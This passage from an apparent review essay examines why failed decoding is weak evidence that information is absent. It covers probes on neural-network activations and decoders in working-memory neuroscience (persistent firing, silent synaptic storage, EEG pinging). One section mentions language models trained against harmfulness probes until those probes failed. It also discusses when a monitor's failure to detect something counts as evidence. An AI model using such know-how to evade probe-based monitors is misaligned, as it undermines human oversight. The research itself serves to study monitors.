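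The reader must therefore be at least as strong as the rest of the network. *LEACE* likewise makes the inference depend on how expressive the reader is relative to the model. A linear probe in a middle layer is much weaker than the many nonlinear layers that follow it. The gap is smallest just before the output, where a language model uses a single linear map to turn its activations into a score for each possible next token. Even there, a linear probe doesn't exactly match the rest of the network, because choosing a token from the scores adds a kind of threshold, and a threshold raised the result in the product example to 75%.

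The probe must also read the same activations that the rest of the network uses. A probe at one token position doesn't, because later layers also draw on other positions through attention.

Finally, there must be enough data to find the best reader in V. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate of usable information from N examples. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N and grows with the complexity of V. For a yes-or-no variable, 1,000 examples, and predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%, one of the bound's two terms is about 0.46 nats at 90% confidence. The variable carries at most 0.69 nats, so the bound is too loose to establish that the information is absent. A separate test set measures the fitted probe's performance more precisely but doesn't show whether V contains a better one. Strong readers make this problem worse because they have more parameters to fit. For 4,096 activations,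 a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million.

Even when all three requirements hold, the argument applies only to effects that do not cancel out when averaged over the tested inputs. Suppose the output is yr, where r is another variable that is +1 or −1 equally often and independently of y. Changing y always flips the output, but the output alone provides no information about y. To detect the effect of y, a researcher has to repeat the test with r held fixed.

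A probe can also be too powerful to show what a network can use. Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear block above the code in their toy network, leaving only a linear output. A neural-network probe could still explain 93% of the unwanted feature's variance, but the model's accuracy fell to 0.50. The rest of the network could not use the feature, and a linear probe's failure would have been better evidence of that.

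### Reasons to expect linear features

Nonlinear codes would matter little in practice if models rarely used them, and there are reasons to expect models to use mostly linear codes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason based on the architecture. The residual stream passes through linear maps when attention copies information between positions and when the model scores the next token. If one of these maps reads out a feature directly, that feature must have a consistent linear effect on the result, so it must occupy the same directions in every context.

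The proof assumes that a linear map reads the feature, which is the point in dispute. A variable stored as a product for the next nonlinear layer to unpack violates that assumption. In their own experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with a nonlinear one, so nothing forced the representation to be linear. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a solution known from earlier work, and the linear probe succeeded.

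Existing measurements mostly suggest that features are linear. Nadaf's work on steering and decoding compared increasingly powerful ways of reading an answer from activations, across 72 combinations of model and task. Applying the model's own output map directly to earlier activations recovered the answer in 61. Adding a learned correction recovered it in one more, a neural-network probe recovered it in another five, and no method recovered it in the remaining five. Fel and colleagues trained language models against probes for harmfulness until the original probes failed, then fitted new ones. A nonlinear probe improved on a new linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes raised accuracy across models but did not change any conclusions. A linear probe's failure is therefore some evidence that a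 variable is absent if models usually store that variable linearly, but only weak evidence if the variable is itself a product, as agreement is.

A linear probe can also fail to recover a feature that the network represents linearly. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) note in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this can happen under superposition, where a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has activations, so that the features' directions overlap and interfere.

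### The cost of a more flexible probe

The strongest reader researchers can train is not always the best choice, because it may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Nadaf's neural-network probe placed the correct colour of an object among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but the same probe scored 88% to 99% on a control task. Without the control, Nadaf would have wrongly called the colour decodable in all six models.

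Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, reports a similar problem in models that predict the properties of molecules. Steier subtracted the part of each molecule's activations that its chemical composition could predict linearly, then tried to recover average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe recovered almost nothing. Boosted trees, a flexible kind of predictor, recovered 68% to 95% of the variance, but Steier calls the trees' scores misleading.

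That verdict is only partly right, because subtracting the linear part leaves any nonlinear trace in place, and the trees may have read it correctly. The subtraction may also have created a trace. EleutherAI warns that an erasure method that uses each case's true label can increase the information available to nonlinear readers, and Steier's procedure uses each molecule's true composition. Suppose an activation takes only whole-number values and the procedure subtracts 0.3 from every positive case. The class means may now match, but a nonlinear reader can identify the positives by their decimals. The trees' success is therefore weak evidence about how the original model stored composition.

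Even a linear probe can recover variables that a network hasn't learned to represent, if the probe has enough activations to work with. Kutluozen and colleagues passed two hidden variables through a random nonlinear map and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, because the information had survived from the input.

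A linear probe's success thus reveals more about the model than a flexible probe's success, because a linear probe can compute less on its own. A flexible probe's failure reveals more than a linear probe's failure, provided the flexible probe had enough data. Otherwise it may overfit, as in Lee and Kondor's results on agreement, where a full quadratic reader of the same scores had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training examples but only 0.82 to 0.87 on new ones. The simpler product reader did better on new examples because it had far fewer parameters to fit. An operator who wants to treat a monitor's failure to detect something as evidence of absence needs a probe flexible enough to read the formats the model might plausibly use, with enough labelled data and control tasks to check that a failure isn't just due to a poor fit.

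### Failures that a stronger reader cannot fix

The model may compute the variable in a later layer than the one the probe reads, store it at a different token, or not compute it until a question requires it. The probe's labels may also not match the distinction the network makes. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were trained to distinguish black pieces from white, but the network represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

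## Brain recordings and the dispute over silent working memory

For decades, neuroscientists had little reason to propose activity-silent storage, because the signal of a remembered item seemed to last as long as the memory. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (2021) traces this finding to an American and a Japanese laboratory that were recording from the prefrontal cortex of macaques by 1971. Some neurons there fired above their resting rate for as long as the animal had to remember.

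In the standard demonstration of persistent activity, by Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic (1989), a monkey stares at a central point while a light flashes at one of eight positions, waits 3 or 6 seconds, and then looks to where the light was. Many prefrontal neurons fired throughout the delay, each for only one or two positions. Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory*, attribute this activity to recurrent connections. Neurons that prefer similar positions excite one another, so their firing outlasts the light. In models of such a network, the peak of activity drifts during the delay, and the remembered position drifts with it. Recordings are consistent with this drift. Late in the delay, firing differed slightly between trials on which the monkey looked too far clockwise and trials on which it looked too far counterclockwise.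 Delay firing is also weaker on trials that end in an error.

The account had difficulty explaining unattended items, which a person must remember but doesn't need yet. *Is Activity Silent Working Memory Simply Episodic Memory?* (Beukers, Buschman and colleagues, 2021) describes the main experiment. Participants see two items, and after the items disappear, a cue indicates which one will be tested next. A second cue and a second test follow. Decoders of brain scans (fMRI) and scalp recordings (EEG) could identify both items at first. After the first cue, they could identify only the cued item, and their score for the other fell to baseline. If the second cue indicated the other item, the decoders could identify it again.

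*'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) reports a similar gap in single neurons. When monkeys had to attend to one place while remembering another, the firing that signalled the remembered place almost disappeared, even on trials they went on to get right. The firing returned when the competing task ended.

### Storage in synapses

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks had already proposed in 2008 how a memory could outlast the firing that created it. When a neuron fires, calcium enters its terminals and takes a second or so to clear. While the calcium remains, each new spike releases more transmitter, so the neuron's outgoing synapses are temporarily stronger. Let u be the fraction of available transmitter that a spike releases and x the fraction that is available. Between spikes, both return to their resting values:

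du/dt = (U − u)/τ_F

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_D

At each spike, u rises by U(1 − u) and x then falls by ux. The synapse's strength is proportional to ux. In the 2008 model, U is 0.2, τ_F is 1.5 seconds and τ_D is 0.2 seconds, so the transmitter recovers long before the calcium clears.

Five rapid spikes raise u from 0.20 to about 0.74. After one second without firing, u is still 0.48, more than twice its resting value, and the transmitter supply has almost fully recovered. If the whole network now receives the same unspecific input, the neurons that coded the item excite one another more strongly than the other neurons do, and they fire together. A decoder can read the item from this burst, which also raises the calcium again. Before the burst, the neurons may fire at their resting rate, in which case no decoder of firing can recover the item even though the network holds it.

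The trace fades quickly. In the same example, u falls to 0.27 after three seconds and 0.22 after five, so a longer memory needs occasional bursts to refresh it. Mongillo and Tsodyks have since modelled a slower kind of synaptic strengthening that lasts several seconds. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* (2026) notes that this newer model is conceptual and is not based on particular recordings. Direct evidence is hard to get because researchers must record from two connected neurons to watch a synapse change. Stokes puts the share of connected pairs at 1–2% in the rat study that managed it.

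Stokes built a wider theory on this idea, the dynamic coding framework. It distinguishes a network's activity state a, which electrodes measure, from its hidden state h, which includes the current strengths of its synapses. In symbols, with i for the input,

aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ, iₜ, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = G(hₜ, aₜ)

The hidden state determines how the network responds to input, and each response changes the hidden state. On this view, working memory is a temporary change in how the network will respond, and neurons don't need to keep firing to maintain it. The framework predicts that the same stimulus will evoke different responses depending on what the network is holding in memory. The impulse experiments on human memory are based on this prediction.

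Stokes also argues that silent storage saves energy, since the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, mostly on spikes and their effects. But the saving may be small. Stokes concedes that a persistent code could use few neurons, and Constantinidis and colleagues point out that persistent activity need not raise the population's total firing, because some neurons fire less while others fire more.

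### Steady firing or bursts

In 2018 the *Journal of Neuroscience* printed two opposed papers on whether firing persists. Constantinidis and colleagues defended persistent activity, mostly by questioning the null results against it. Any one remembered stimulus engages only a small minority of prefrontal neurons. A researcher who tests a neuron with an arbitrary stimulus, or records from the wrong part of the prefrontal cortex, should expect to find nothing. Some studies had found very few neurons that coded colour, but Constantinidis and colleagues replied that 5–15% of neurons may be enough to store a colour and that these may cluster in patches. They also doubted that synapses alone could support tasks in which the contents of memory change from second to second.

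Lundqvist, Herman and Miller (2018), in *Working Memory*, answer that persistence is largely a product of averaging. If a neuron fires one burst per trial, lasting a tenth of the delay and occurring at a different moment each time, its firing rate averaged over hundreds of trials looks low and steady throughout the delay. In a response printed with the paper by Constantinidis and colleagues, Lundqvist reports that activity that looked persistent in a 2007 analysis turned out to be sparse when his group analysed the same recordings trial by trial.

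Constantinidis and colleagues objected to this on statistical grounds. Random bursts should make spike counts vary more between trials during the delay than before it, but the measured variation goes down. Lundqvist answers that the bursts are random only before the stimulus, after which the task influences their timing. Lundqvist, Rose and colleagues (2022) pursued the point in *Reduced variability of bursting activity during working memory*. The objection seems to assume that burst timing stays random during the delay, which nobody had established, so it can't rule out bursts.

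The two camps disagree less than the titles suggest, since both hold that firing during the delay matters for memory. Lundqvist and his co-authors add that synapses hold the remembered item between bursts of firing. The Picower Institute's *To understand working memory, scientists must resolve this debate* lists what these researchers thought would settle the dispute, including recordings from whole populations of neurons and separate analysis of every trial.

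### Off states in monkey cortex

*Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, 2025, with Constantinidis as senior author) reports recordings of this kind. The team used probes that pick up many neurons at once and recorded 2,297 single neurons over 13 sessions from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the eye-movement task. On one trial with a light at the lower right, the summed firing of 253 units (single neurons and small unseparated groups) was significantly above baseline in 57 of 60 time bins. For a position that the same site did not prefer, it was above baseline in only one bin. If the team had tested only the second position, they would have concluded that there was no persistent activity.

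They then looked for moments when a whole population falls silent by pooling the spikes of neurons with the same preferred position and measuring the longest gap on each trial. Groups that fire more normally have shorter gaps. Shared silences would weaken this relation, because the silence rather than the firing rate would determine the longest gap. For comparison, they shuffled trials between neurons, which removes shared silences. The relation was stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data (p = 0.002), the opposite of what shared silences would produce, so the neurons tended to fire during one another's pauses.

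A memory may not be continuously readable even when neurons fire continuously, because the neurons that are firing may prefer positions other than the remembered one. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (2024) reported that prefrontal populations alternate between "on" states, in which a decoder can read the memory, and "off" states, in which it can't. Mozumder and colleagues also found these states, using a classifier trained to tell each position from the one opposite. They labelled a moment "off" when the classifier's confidence was low compared with chance. The neurons' preference for particular positions was 77.6% weaker in off states than in on states.

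That figure probably overstates the lapse, because selecting moments when a classifier does badly also selects moments when random noise obscured the signal in the same neurons. A second brain area gives a cleaner measure. In seven further sessions, Mozumder and colleagues recorded from prefrontal and parietal cortex together and measured selectivity in each area during the other's off states. Parietal selectivity fell by 30.3% during prefrontal off states, and prefrontal selectivity fell by 11.7% during parietal ones. Both drops were statistically significant, so the lapses are partly shared, but most of the signal in the other area survived. A decoder limited to one area would therefore often find nothing while the memory was still readable in the other. In prefrontal cortex, the balance of on and off states also differed between correct and error trials.

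### Retrieval from episodic memory

These monkeys had only one item to remember, so the results don't explain why unattended items became undecodable in people. Beukers and colleagues accept that those items leave no trace in ongoing activity, but they question whether the brain needs a special short-lived store to hold them. Episodic memory, which depends on the hippocampus and the surrounding medial temporal lobe, already records experiences immediately in lasting synaptic changes and recalls them later. A participant could stop holding the unattended item in working memory and recall it from episodic memory when the second cue arrives.

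The usual objection is that working-memory tasks reuse a few stimuli over many trials. Lasting traces would accumulate, and a participant would confuse this trial's tilted line with the last one's. Beukers and colleagues answer that each trace also records its context, such as which trial it belongs to and whether the item came first or second. The brain keeps the current context active and uses it to find the right trace. Keeping the context active takes little capacity, because a label for "this trial, second item" only has to differ from a few alternatives, while the item itself may need fine detail.

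Some evidence from patients fits this account, since people with damage to the medial temporal lobe do worse on visual memory tasks with delays as short as four seconds, and possibly one second. Unlike the synaptic theory, the account predicts that disrupting the hippocampus should impair memory for the unattended item. Beukers and colleagues do not claim to rule out short-lived synaptic storage, and they note that other brain structures might also hold lasting traces. If their account is right, the decoders found nothing because the ongoing activity did not carry the item, and it was a mistake to infer a new kind of working memory from its absence there.

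### Unattended items in single neurons

In *Unattended working memory items are coded by persistent activity*, Paluch, Magnuski and colleagues (2025) challenge the premise that both explanations share. They recorded from neurons in the medial temporal lobes of 12 patients. The patients had epilepsy that drugs did not control, and their doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of the seizures (Science in Poland, *Sustained neural activity is needed to keep thoughts in working memory*). Each patient saw two familiar images, kept one in mind for immediate use and remembered the other for later, and had to shift attention between them.

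The neurons that coded the unattended image kept firing, and their activity remained specific to that image. The pattern of activity changed after the cue, which suggests that the brain had converted the image to a different format. Paluch and colleagues could decode the unattended image on single trials from image-selective cells they had picked out beforehand, but not when they used all the medial temporal cells they had recorded.

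The full population includes the selective cells, so it contains at least as much information about the image as they do. A researcher who had analysed only the full population would still have got a null result from single-neuron recordings inside the brain, and might well have taken it as strong support for silent storage.

Picking cells in advance is sound as long as the choice doesn't depend on the activity to be decoded. Otherwise the researcher may select cells whose noise happened to match the labels. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* (2024), which covers 21 other patients, describes a safe procedure. The patients first looked at images in a separate screening task, and the memory task used only images to which some cell had responded very selectively.

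Paluch and colleagues show that neurons can fire persistently for an unattended item, which removes much of the reason for inferring silent storage from failed decoding. They don't show that firing is the only store. Synapses could change at the same time, and the firing could reflect repeated retrieval from episodic memory, since these cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, which episodic memory depends on. The recordings also leave open whether the prefrontal and visual cortex kept any signal. *Persistently active neurons in human medial frontal and medial temporal lobe* (2017) had already shown that medial temporal neurons fire persistently for items a person is simply holding in mind, and the new finding is that this firing continues when attention has moved elsewhere.

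### How uninformative cells hide a signal

Extra cells can make a decoder fail because it has to learn which cells are informative from a limited number of trials. In one simple decoder, the weight on each cell is the difference between its average firing for image A and for image B. For a cell whose firing doesn't depend on the image, the true difference is zero, but the measured difference almost never is. Each such cell therefore gets a small random weight and adds a little noise to the decoder's score on every new trial, so hundreds of them add a lot.

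Suppose N cells have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are n training trials, half for each image. Let Δ² be the sum of the squared true differences over all the cells. The distance between the two images' average scores on new trials, in standard deviations of the score, is then roughly

d′ ≈ Δ² / √(Δ² + 4N/n)

and the AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d′/√2. Only informative cells contribute to Δ², while every cell adds to the term 4N/n. With four informative cells, each differing by half a standard deviation between the images, Δ² is 1, and the formula gives:

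| Cells in the decoder | Training trials | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 informative | 40 | 0.72 |
| 4 informative, 36 uninformative | 40 | 0.62 |
| 4 informative, 396 uninformative | 40 | 0.54 |
| 4 informative, 396 uninformative | 4,000 | 0.72 |

On 40 new trials, chance alone moves the AUROC by about 0.09 either way, which is too much to distinguish 0.54 from 0.5. With a hundred times as many cells, the decoder needs a hundred times as many trials to reach the same score. If trials were unlimited, the extra cells would do no harm, and they might help if they shared noise with the informative cells, because the decoder could subtract that noise. But patients with implanted electrodes can't do thousands of trials. Selecting cells beforehand uses another source of information to identify the informative ones, which the decoder can't do reliably from so few trials.

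This problem is worse for EEG and fMRI, because they blend the cells' signals before any decoder receives them. If a few scattered cells carry the item, the blended signal hardly changes, and a decoder cannot separate those cells afterwards. EEG and fMRI could therefore miss an item that single neurons were still coding.

### Codes that change format

Paluch and colleagues saw the pattern change after the cue, which suggests another reason a decoder can fail. A decoder learns the pattern that represents an item under some conditions, but the brain may later represent the same item with a different pattern. Researchers test for this by training a decoder at one moment of the trial and applying it at every other moment. If the code is stable, the decoder works throughout the trial, but if the code is dynamic, a decoder trained at any given moment works only around that moment. Stokes describes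 a dynamic code in monkey prefrontal cortex, where the pattern during the delay was not a continuation of the one the item had first evoked.

The geometry is simple. Let d₁ be the difference between the average activity for items A and B at the time of training, and d₂ the same difference at the time of testing. A decoder that uses d₁ as its weights separates the items at the later time in proportion to

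d₁ · d₂ = |d₁| |d₂| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two differences. At 90 degrees the old decoder is at chance, however strong the new signal is. Beyond 90 degrees it does worse than chance, because it takes A for B.

Constantinidis and colleagues dispute how much the code changes. They cite population analyses in which the activity pattern changes between the stimulus and the delay but then stays stable, even though individual neurons start firing faster or slower. Both sides therefore accept at least one change of format, between seeing and remembering. A decoder trained while the item is on the screen could fail during the delay for that reason alone.

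The format in which the brain stores an item also changes with the item's priority. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* (Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers, 2020) discusses two fMRI studies in which a classifier trained on attended items scored below chance on unattended ones. The brain had kept the unattended items in roughly the reverse of their attended pattern, so this score was evidence that they were still stored. In other recordings, from monkeys, a cue moved an item into a pattern at right angles to the old one, where the old decoder would have detected nothing.

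Reversal can also hide an item from a decoder trained on both states at once. If the patterns for A and B swap when the items go from attended to unattended, and both states are equally common in the training data, the average difference between A and B is zero. The information is again in the product of two activations, with priority as one of the factors, so a linear decoder succeeds only if the researcher knows the two states and trains on each separately. The location of the information can also change. Stokes and colleagues describe fMRI results in which attended items were decodable from visual, parietal and prefrontal areas, and unattended ones only from parts of the parietal and frontal cortex.

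### Functionally latent and physically silent memories

Much of the dispute treated "unattended" and "silent" as if they went together. Stokes and colleagues argue that they are separate properties. Their example is a speaker who gets a two-part question after a talk. While answering the first part, the speaker has to remember the second without letting it interfere. The first part is functionally active, because it guides what the speaker is doing now, and the second is functionally latent. Whether neurons carry either part by firing is a different matter, and all four combinations are possible:

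| | Content-specific firing | No content-specific firing |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally active | Firing drives the response | Altered synapses turn the next input into the right response |
| Functionally latent | Neurons fire in a pattern that does not affect the current response | Altered synapses hold the item until something reactivates it |

The lower left combination is possible because a brain area responds to only some patterns in the signals it receives. If the area weights its inputs by w and the latent item has the pattern m, the item has no effect on the area when w · m = 0. Stokes and colleagues cite the example of the premotor cortex, which can prepare a reach in a pattern that doesn't drive the motor cortex until it is time to move. The unattended images in the study by Paluch and colleagues also seem to belong here. The upper right combination is just as important because silent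 storage isn't necessarily dormant. A synaptic change can determine how a person responds to the very next stimulus.

An EEG experiment by Muhle-Karbe and colleagues shows how to study an item's function separately from its decodability. Participants held two items in memory, one for the current decision and one for later, and both were decodable. Participants responded faster on trials when the current item was more clearly decodable. How clearly the item held for later could be decoded made no difference to the current response, but it did reflect how well the participant remembered that item on other trials, when it was the current one.

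Decoding alone cannot show which column of this table an undecodable item belongs in. It may belong in the right-hand column, or it may belong in the left-hand one, with firing too weak, too sparse or in the wrong format for the decoder. Pinging can make such items easier to detect, but Stokes and colleagues accept that it does not by itself distinguish altered synapses from faint persistent firing. Interventions can also mislead, because deleting a latent item should impair the later response but not the current one. An experimenter who checks only the current response would wrongly conclude that the brain does not use the item.

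## Impulse experiments on human working memory

Impulse experiments test the prediction that a silently stored memory changes how the brain responds to the next stimulus. While a participant is remembering an item, researchers show an unrelated picture, the same one on every trial, and try to decode the item from the brain's response. Researchers also call the method pinging, by analogy with sonar, which maps the seabed from the echoes of a known sound pulse.

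In the notation of Stokes's framework (activity a, input i, hidden state h), the responses r to a ping for two remembered items A and B differ by

r_A − r_B = F(a_A, i, h_A) − F(a_B, i, h_B)

The input is the same in both terms, so it cannot cause a difference by itself. A decoder that separates A from B after the ping has therefore detected a difference in h, in a, or in both. To attribute the difference to the hidden state alone, a researcher also has to show that a_A and a_B were the same before the ping. The usual evidence for that is a decoder scoring at chance, so the case for silent storage still depends on a null result.

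### A first test with one remembered item

*Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (Wolff, Ding and colleagues, 2015) tested the method on 24 people. Each participant saw a faint grating (a striped disc) at a random tilt and later judged whether a second grating was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from it. On half of the 1,600 trials, a high-contrast bull's-eye, which participants were told to ignore, appeared about 1.2 seconds into the delay.

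For each trial, the researchers took the voltages x at 17 electrodes over the back of the head and computed the distance

D = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

to the average pattern m of other trials. C is the covariance of the noise, and it stops neighbouring electrodes that share the same noise from counting as separate evidence. They computed D once for trials with a similar tilt and once for trials with a tilt at right angles. If the voltages carry information about the grating, the second distance is larger on average, and the difference between the two is the decoding score.

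The decoding score fell almost to zero during the delay and rose again after the bull's-eye. The rise might have come from participants preparing for the test, which on other trials came at about that moment. To check this, the researchers showed the bull's-eye 60 ms later on some trials than on others. The rise also came about 60 ms later on those trials, so the bull's-eye had caused it.

This experiment was only a proof of concept, since participants had a single item to remember and were attending to it. The grating was decodable to the end of the 1.4-second window when all the trials were analyzed, but the last significant stretch ended at 1.0 seconds when only the bull's-eye trials were used. The participants and the task were the same, but half the data was too little to detect the signal in the last 0.4 seconds, so the null result there did not mean the signal was absent.

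### Discarded and unattended items

Looking at a grating may leave a trace in the visual system whether or not the person remembers it, and a ping might reveal that trace instead of a memory. The first experiment in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) addressed this. Thirty participants saw two gratings side by side, and then a cue showed which one would be tested. The cue was always right, so participants could forget the other grating. Both gratings were on screen for the same time, so a trace left by viewing alone should have appeared for both.

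The cued grating was decodable from 148 to 398 ms after the start of the ping (P = 0.002), but the discarded one was not (P = 0.687 for the average over 100 to 500 ms). The difference between the two was significant (P = 0.028). Participants answered more accurately on trials where the cued grating was more clearly decodable. They did worse when the discarded grating was clearly decodable, perhaps because they had failed to drop it.

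The second experiment tested unattended items. Its 19 participants had to remember both gratings, and the order of testing was fixed within each block, so they knew which grating to attend to first. The attended grating stayed decodable until the ping, 1.2 seconds after the gratings had appeared. Decoding of the unattended one fell to chance after about 540 ms. The ping made both decodable. For the unattended grating, decoding was significant from 172 to 306 ms (P = 0.011), and its average over the whole response was only just significant (P = 0.045). After the first test, a second ping made the grating that participants still needed decodable (P = 0.012), but not the one they had finished with (P = 0.112).

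Wolff and colleagues concluded that ongoing activity reflects attention, while hidden states reflect the contents of memory. If so, the ping recovered a memory that was absent from ongoing activity.

In both experiments, as in the 2015 study, a decoder trained on the response to the gratings failed on the response to the ping, and vice versa. So the ping does not seem to bring back the pattern that the grating first evoked. This fits the sonar account, since an echo depends on both the pulse and the seabed and only has to differ consistently from one seabed to another. But the evidence is again a failed decoding, and the signal is weaker after a ping than after a grating, so the decoders could have missed a partial return of the original pattern.

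A third experiment, without EEG, tested whether the ping helps people remember. Twenty participants did the task with intervals of 0 to 500 ms between ping and test, and accuracy did not vary detectably with the interval (P = 0.325). The researchers inferred that the ping reads out the memory without altering it. With 20 people, however, a comparison of two intervals has 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.6 standard deviations of the difference in accuracy between them, so a small benefit remains possible.

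### Evidence of an active code before the ping

*Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories* (Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte, 2021) reanalysed the public 2017 data. The original study had decoded from raw voltage. Barbosa and colleagues applied the same decoder to alpha power, the strength of the brain's rhythm at 8 to 12 cycles per second. Slow electrical drifts can swamp a weak signal in the voltage but may affect alpha power less. From alpha power, they could decode the unattended grating throughout the delay, including just before the ping, but not the discarded grating.

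They also tried to make the voltage test more powerful by smoothing the voltages before decoding, averaging the score over the last 200 ms before the ping, and pooling the trials from all participants. Decoding of the unattended grating then came close to significance (p = 0.06), while decoding of the discarded one did not (p = 0.48).

Next they separated sessions with good decoding from sessions with poor decoding, which can result from badly placed electrodes or a thick skull. To keep the selection independent of the test, they ranked the sessions on a random half of the trials and measured decoding on the other half. In the better sessions, the unattended grating was decodable throughout the delay (p = 0.002), while the discarded grating was again not decodable. Decoding rose after the ping only in the better sessions.

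The p-value of 0.002 is less decisive than it looks because it covers the period from 0.25 to 1.2 seconds after the gratings appeared, and the original study had already decoded the unattended grating in the first part of that period. In the last 250 ms before the ping, the relevant period here, p was 0.039. The tests were one-sided, and the researchers had tried more than one way of increasing power. Based on voltage alone, the evidence for an active code would be modest.

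The sustained signal in alpha power is stronger evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Alpha power often follows where a person is attending, and a person can remember a tilt as a place, such as the point on an imaginary circle where the stripes end. Barbosa and colleagues accept that the decoder may have picked up such a place instead of the tilt itself. The original inference still fails, because in either case ongoing activity before the ping depended on which tilt the person was remembering, so a_A and a_B were not the same.

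### How a ping could improve the reading of an active code

If the unattended grating was already active before the ping, the improvement in decoding afterward needs another explanation. Barbosa and colleagues offer two that don't require silent storage.

The first is that the ping reduces noise. A decoder's ability to separate two items depends on

d′ = Δ / σ

where Δ is the difference between the average responses and σ is their standard deviation from trial to trial. A visual stimulus tends to make neural responses more uniform, which lowers σ. In one of their simulations, the noise fell by 30% during the ping and no memory was reactivated. With Δ unchanged, this multiplies d′ by 1/0.7, or 1.43. A d′ of 0.30 would become 0.43, and the AUROC would rise from 0.58 to 0.62. That could be enough to make a weak result significant, although nothing about the memory has changed.

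The second explanation is that the ping boosts the active code, which increases Δ. In a recurrent network where active neurons suppress the rest, giving every neuron the same extra input increases the activity of the active neurons most. Barbosa and colleagues simulated such a network without synaptic changes, and an unspecific input sharpened its representation of the item.

To compare these explanations with silent storage, they looked at how much the response varied between trials. In the recordings, the ping reduced this variability. In their simulation of silent storage, an unspecific input increased it, because reactivation was all or nothing. If it happens on a fraction q of trials and adds an amount m to the response, it adds

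q(1 − q)m²

to the variance. The simulation of persistent firing showed a decrease, like the recordings.

This counts against their particular model of silent storage more than against the general idea. The added variance is greatest when reactivation succeeds on half the trials, and it disappears when reactivation always succeeds. Most EEG variance is also unrelated to the remembered item, so the general drop in variance after a picture could hide a small increase. The simulations also measured variability in spike counts, while the recordings measured it in scalp voltage. On individual trials, clearer decoding went with lower variance in the 2015 data, but the reanalysis found no significant relation in the 2017 data.

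Even the size of the original effect is in doubt. To remove drift, EEG researchers usually subtract from each trial its average voltage over a short baseline period. The 2017 analysis set a new baseline just before the ping. If the voltage at time t is s(t) + n(t), where s is the part that depends on the item and n is noise, the subtraction leaves roughly

s(t) − s(0) + n(t) − n(0)

where time 0 is the baseline. Whatever part of the signal stays the same across the ping cancels out. The decoding score therefore starts near zero even if the item was decodable a moment earlier, and any later change in the signal looks like a recovery from nothing. When Barbosa and colleagues undid this subtraction and kept the baseline from the start of the trial, the rise in decoding after the ping was no longer visible.

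### Colours that disappear from alpha power

The reanalysis left open whether a ping can reveal an item that alpha power does not. Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024) looked for such an item in *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, using colours, which are harder than tilts to remember as locations. Thirty participants each did 1,536 trials. On each trial, they saw two coloured discs one after the other in the centre of the screen, then a digit indicating which colour to report. A white disc served as the ping. Participants then chose the colour on a wheel that was randomly rotated each time.

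The ping revealed both the cued colour (p < 0.001) and the uncued one (p = 0.008), which participants no longer needed. Both colours were decodable from alpha power for a short time after the cue, but only the cued colour remained decodable from 700 ms after the cue until the ping. The ping then made the uncued colour decodable again from the voltage, but not from alpha power.

Participants' errors leaned away from the uncued colour, which shows that it still affected their answers. They had not simply mixed up the two colours, because picking the wrong disc would have shifted their errors towards the uncued colour.

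This is better evidence for silent storage than the gratings provided. The uncued colour was not detected in alpha power, which had revealed the unattended gratings, yet it influenced behaviour and could be recovered with a ping. Kandemir and colleagues call the memory "activity-quiescent, if not altogether silent", and they have good reasons for this caution. They preregistered the main analyses but added the alpha-power analysis afterwards. That analysis did detect the cued colour, which served as a positive control, but this was an easy test because the uncued colour was much weaker, even after the ping. The analysis might therefore have missed faint activity that carried the uncued colour.

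The voltage recordings from this experiment show that a null result can be misleading. Between the cue and the ping, the voltage decoder detected neither colour, even though alpha power carried information about the cued colour for much of that time. This is unsurprising, because the decoder subtracted the average voltage within each 100 ms window, which removes any signal that stays steady for longer than the window. Someone who had seen only the voltage results might have concluded that both colours were in silent storage.

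### Pings that match the remembered item

If a ping only steadies the brain in general, it should not matter whether the ping resembles the remembered item. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues tested this in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (2025), with 30 participants who each completed 2,304 trials. Participants remembered the tilt of a grating with either broad or narrow stripes, and the ping was a set of bull's-eyes with either broad or narrow rings. The width was irrelevant to the task, but visual neurons that prefer a certain tilt also prefer a certain stripe width, so a ping of matching width should drive more of the neurons that had responded to the grating.

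From 100 to 400 ms after the ping, the tilt was decodable with both matching pings (p < 0.001) and non-matching pings (p = 0.038), but decoding was better with matching pings (p = 0.04). Both kinds reduced trial-to-trial variance and alpha power, with no significant difference between them, so a general reduction in noise doesn't explain the advantage of matching. A reduction limited to neurons tuned to the right width might explain it, and the variance measure could miss that because it averages over all electrodes.

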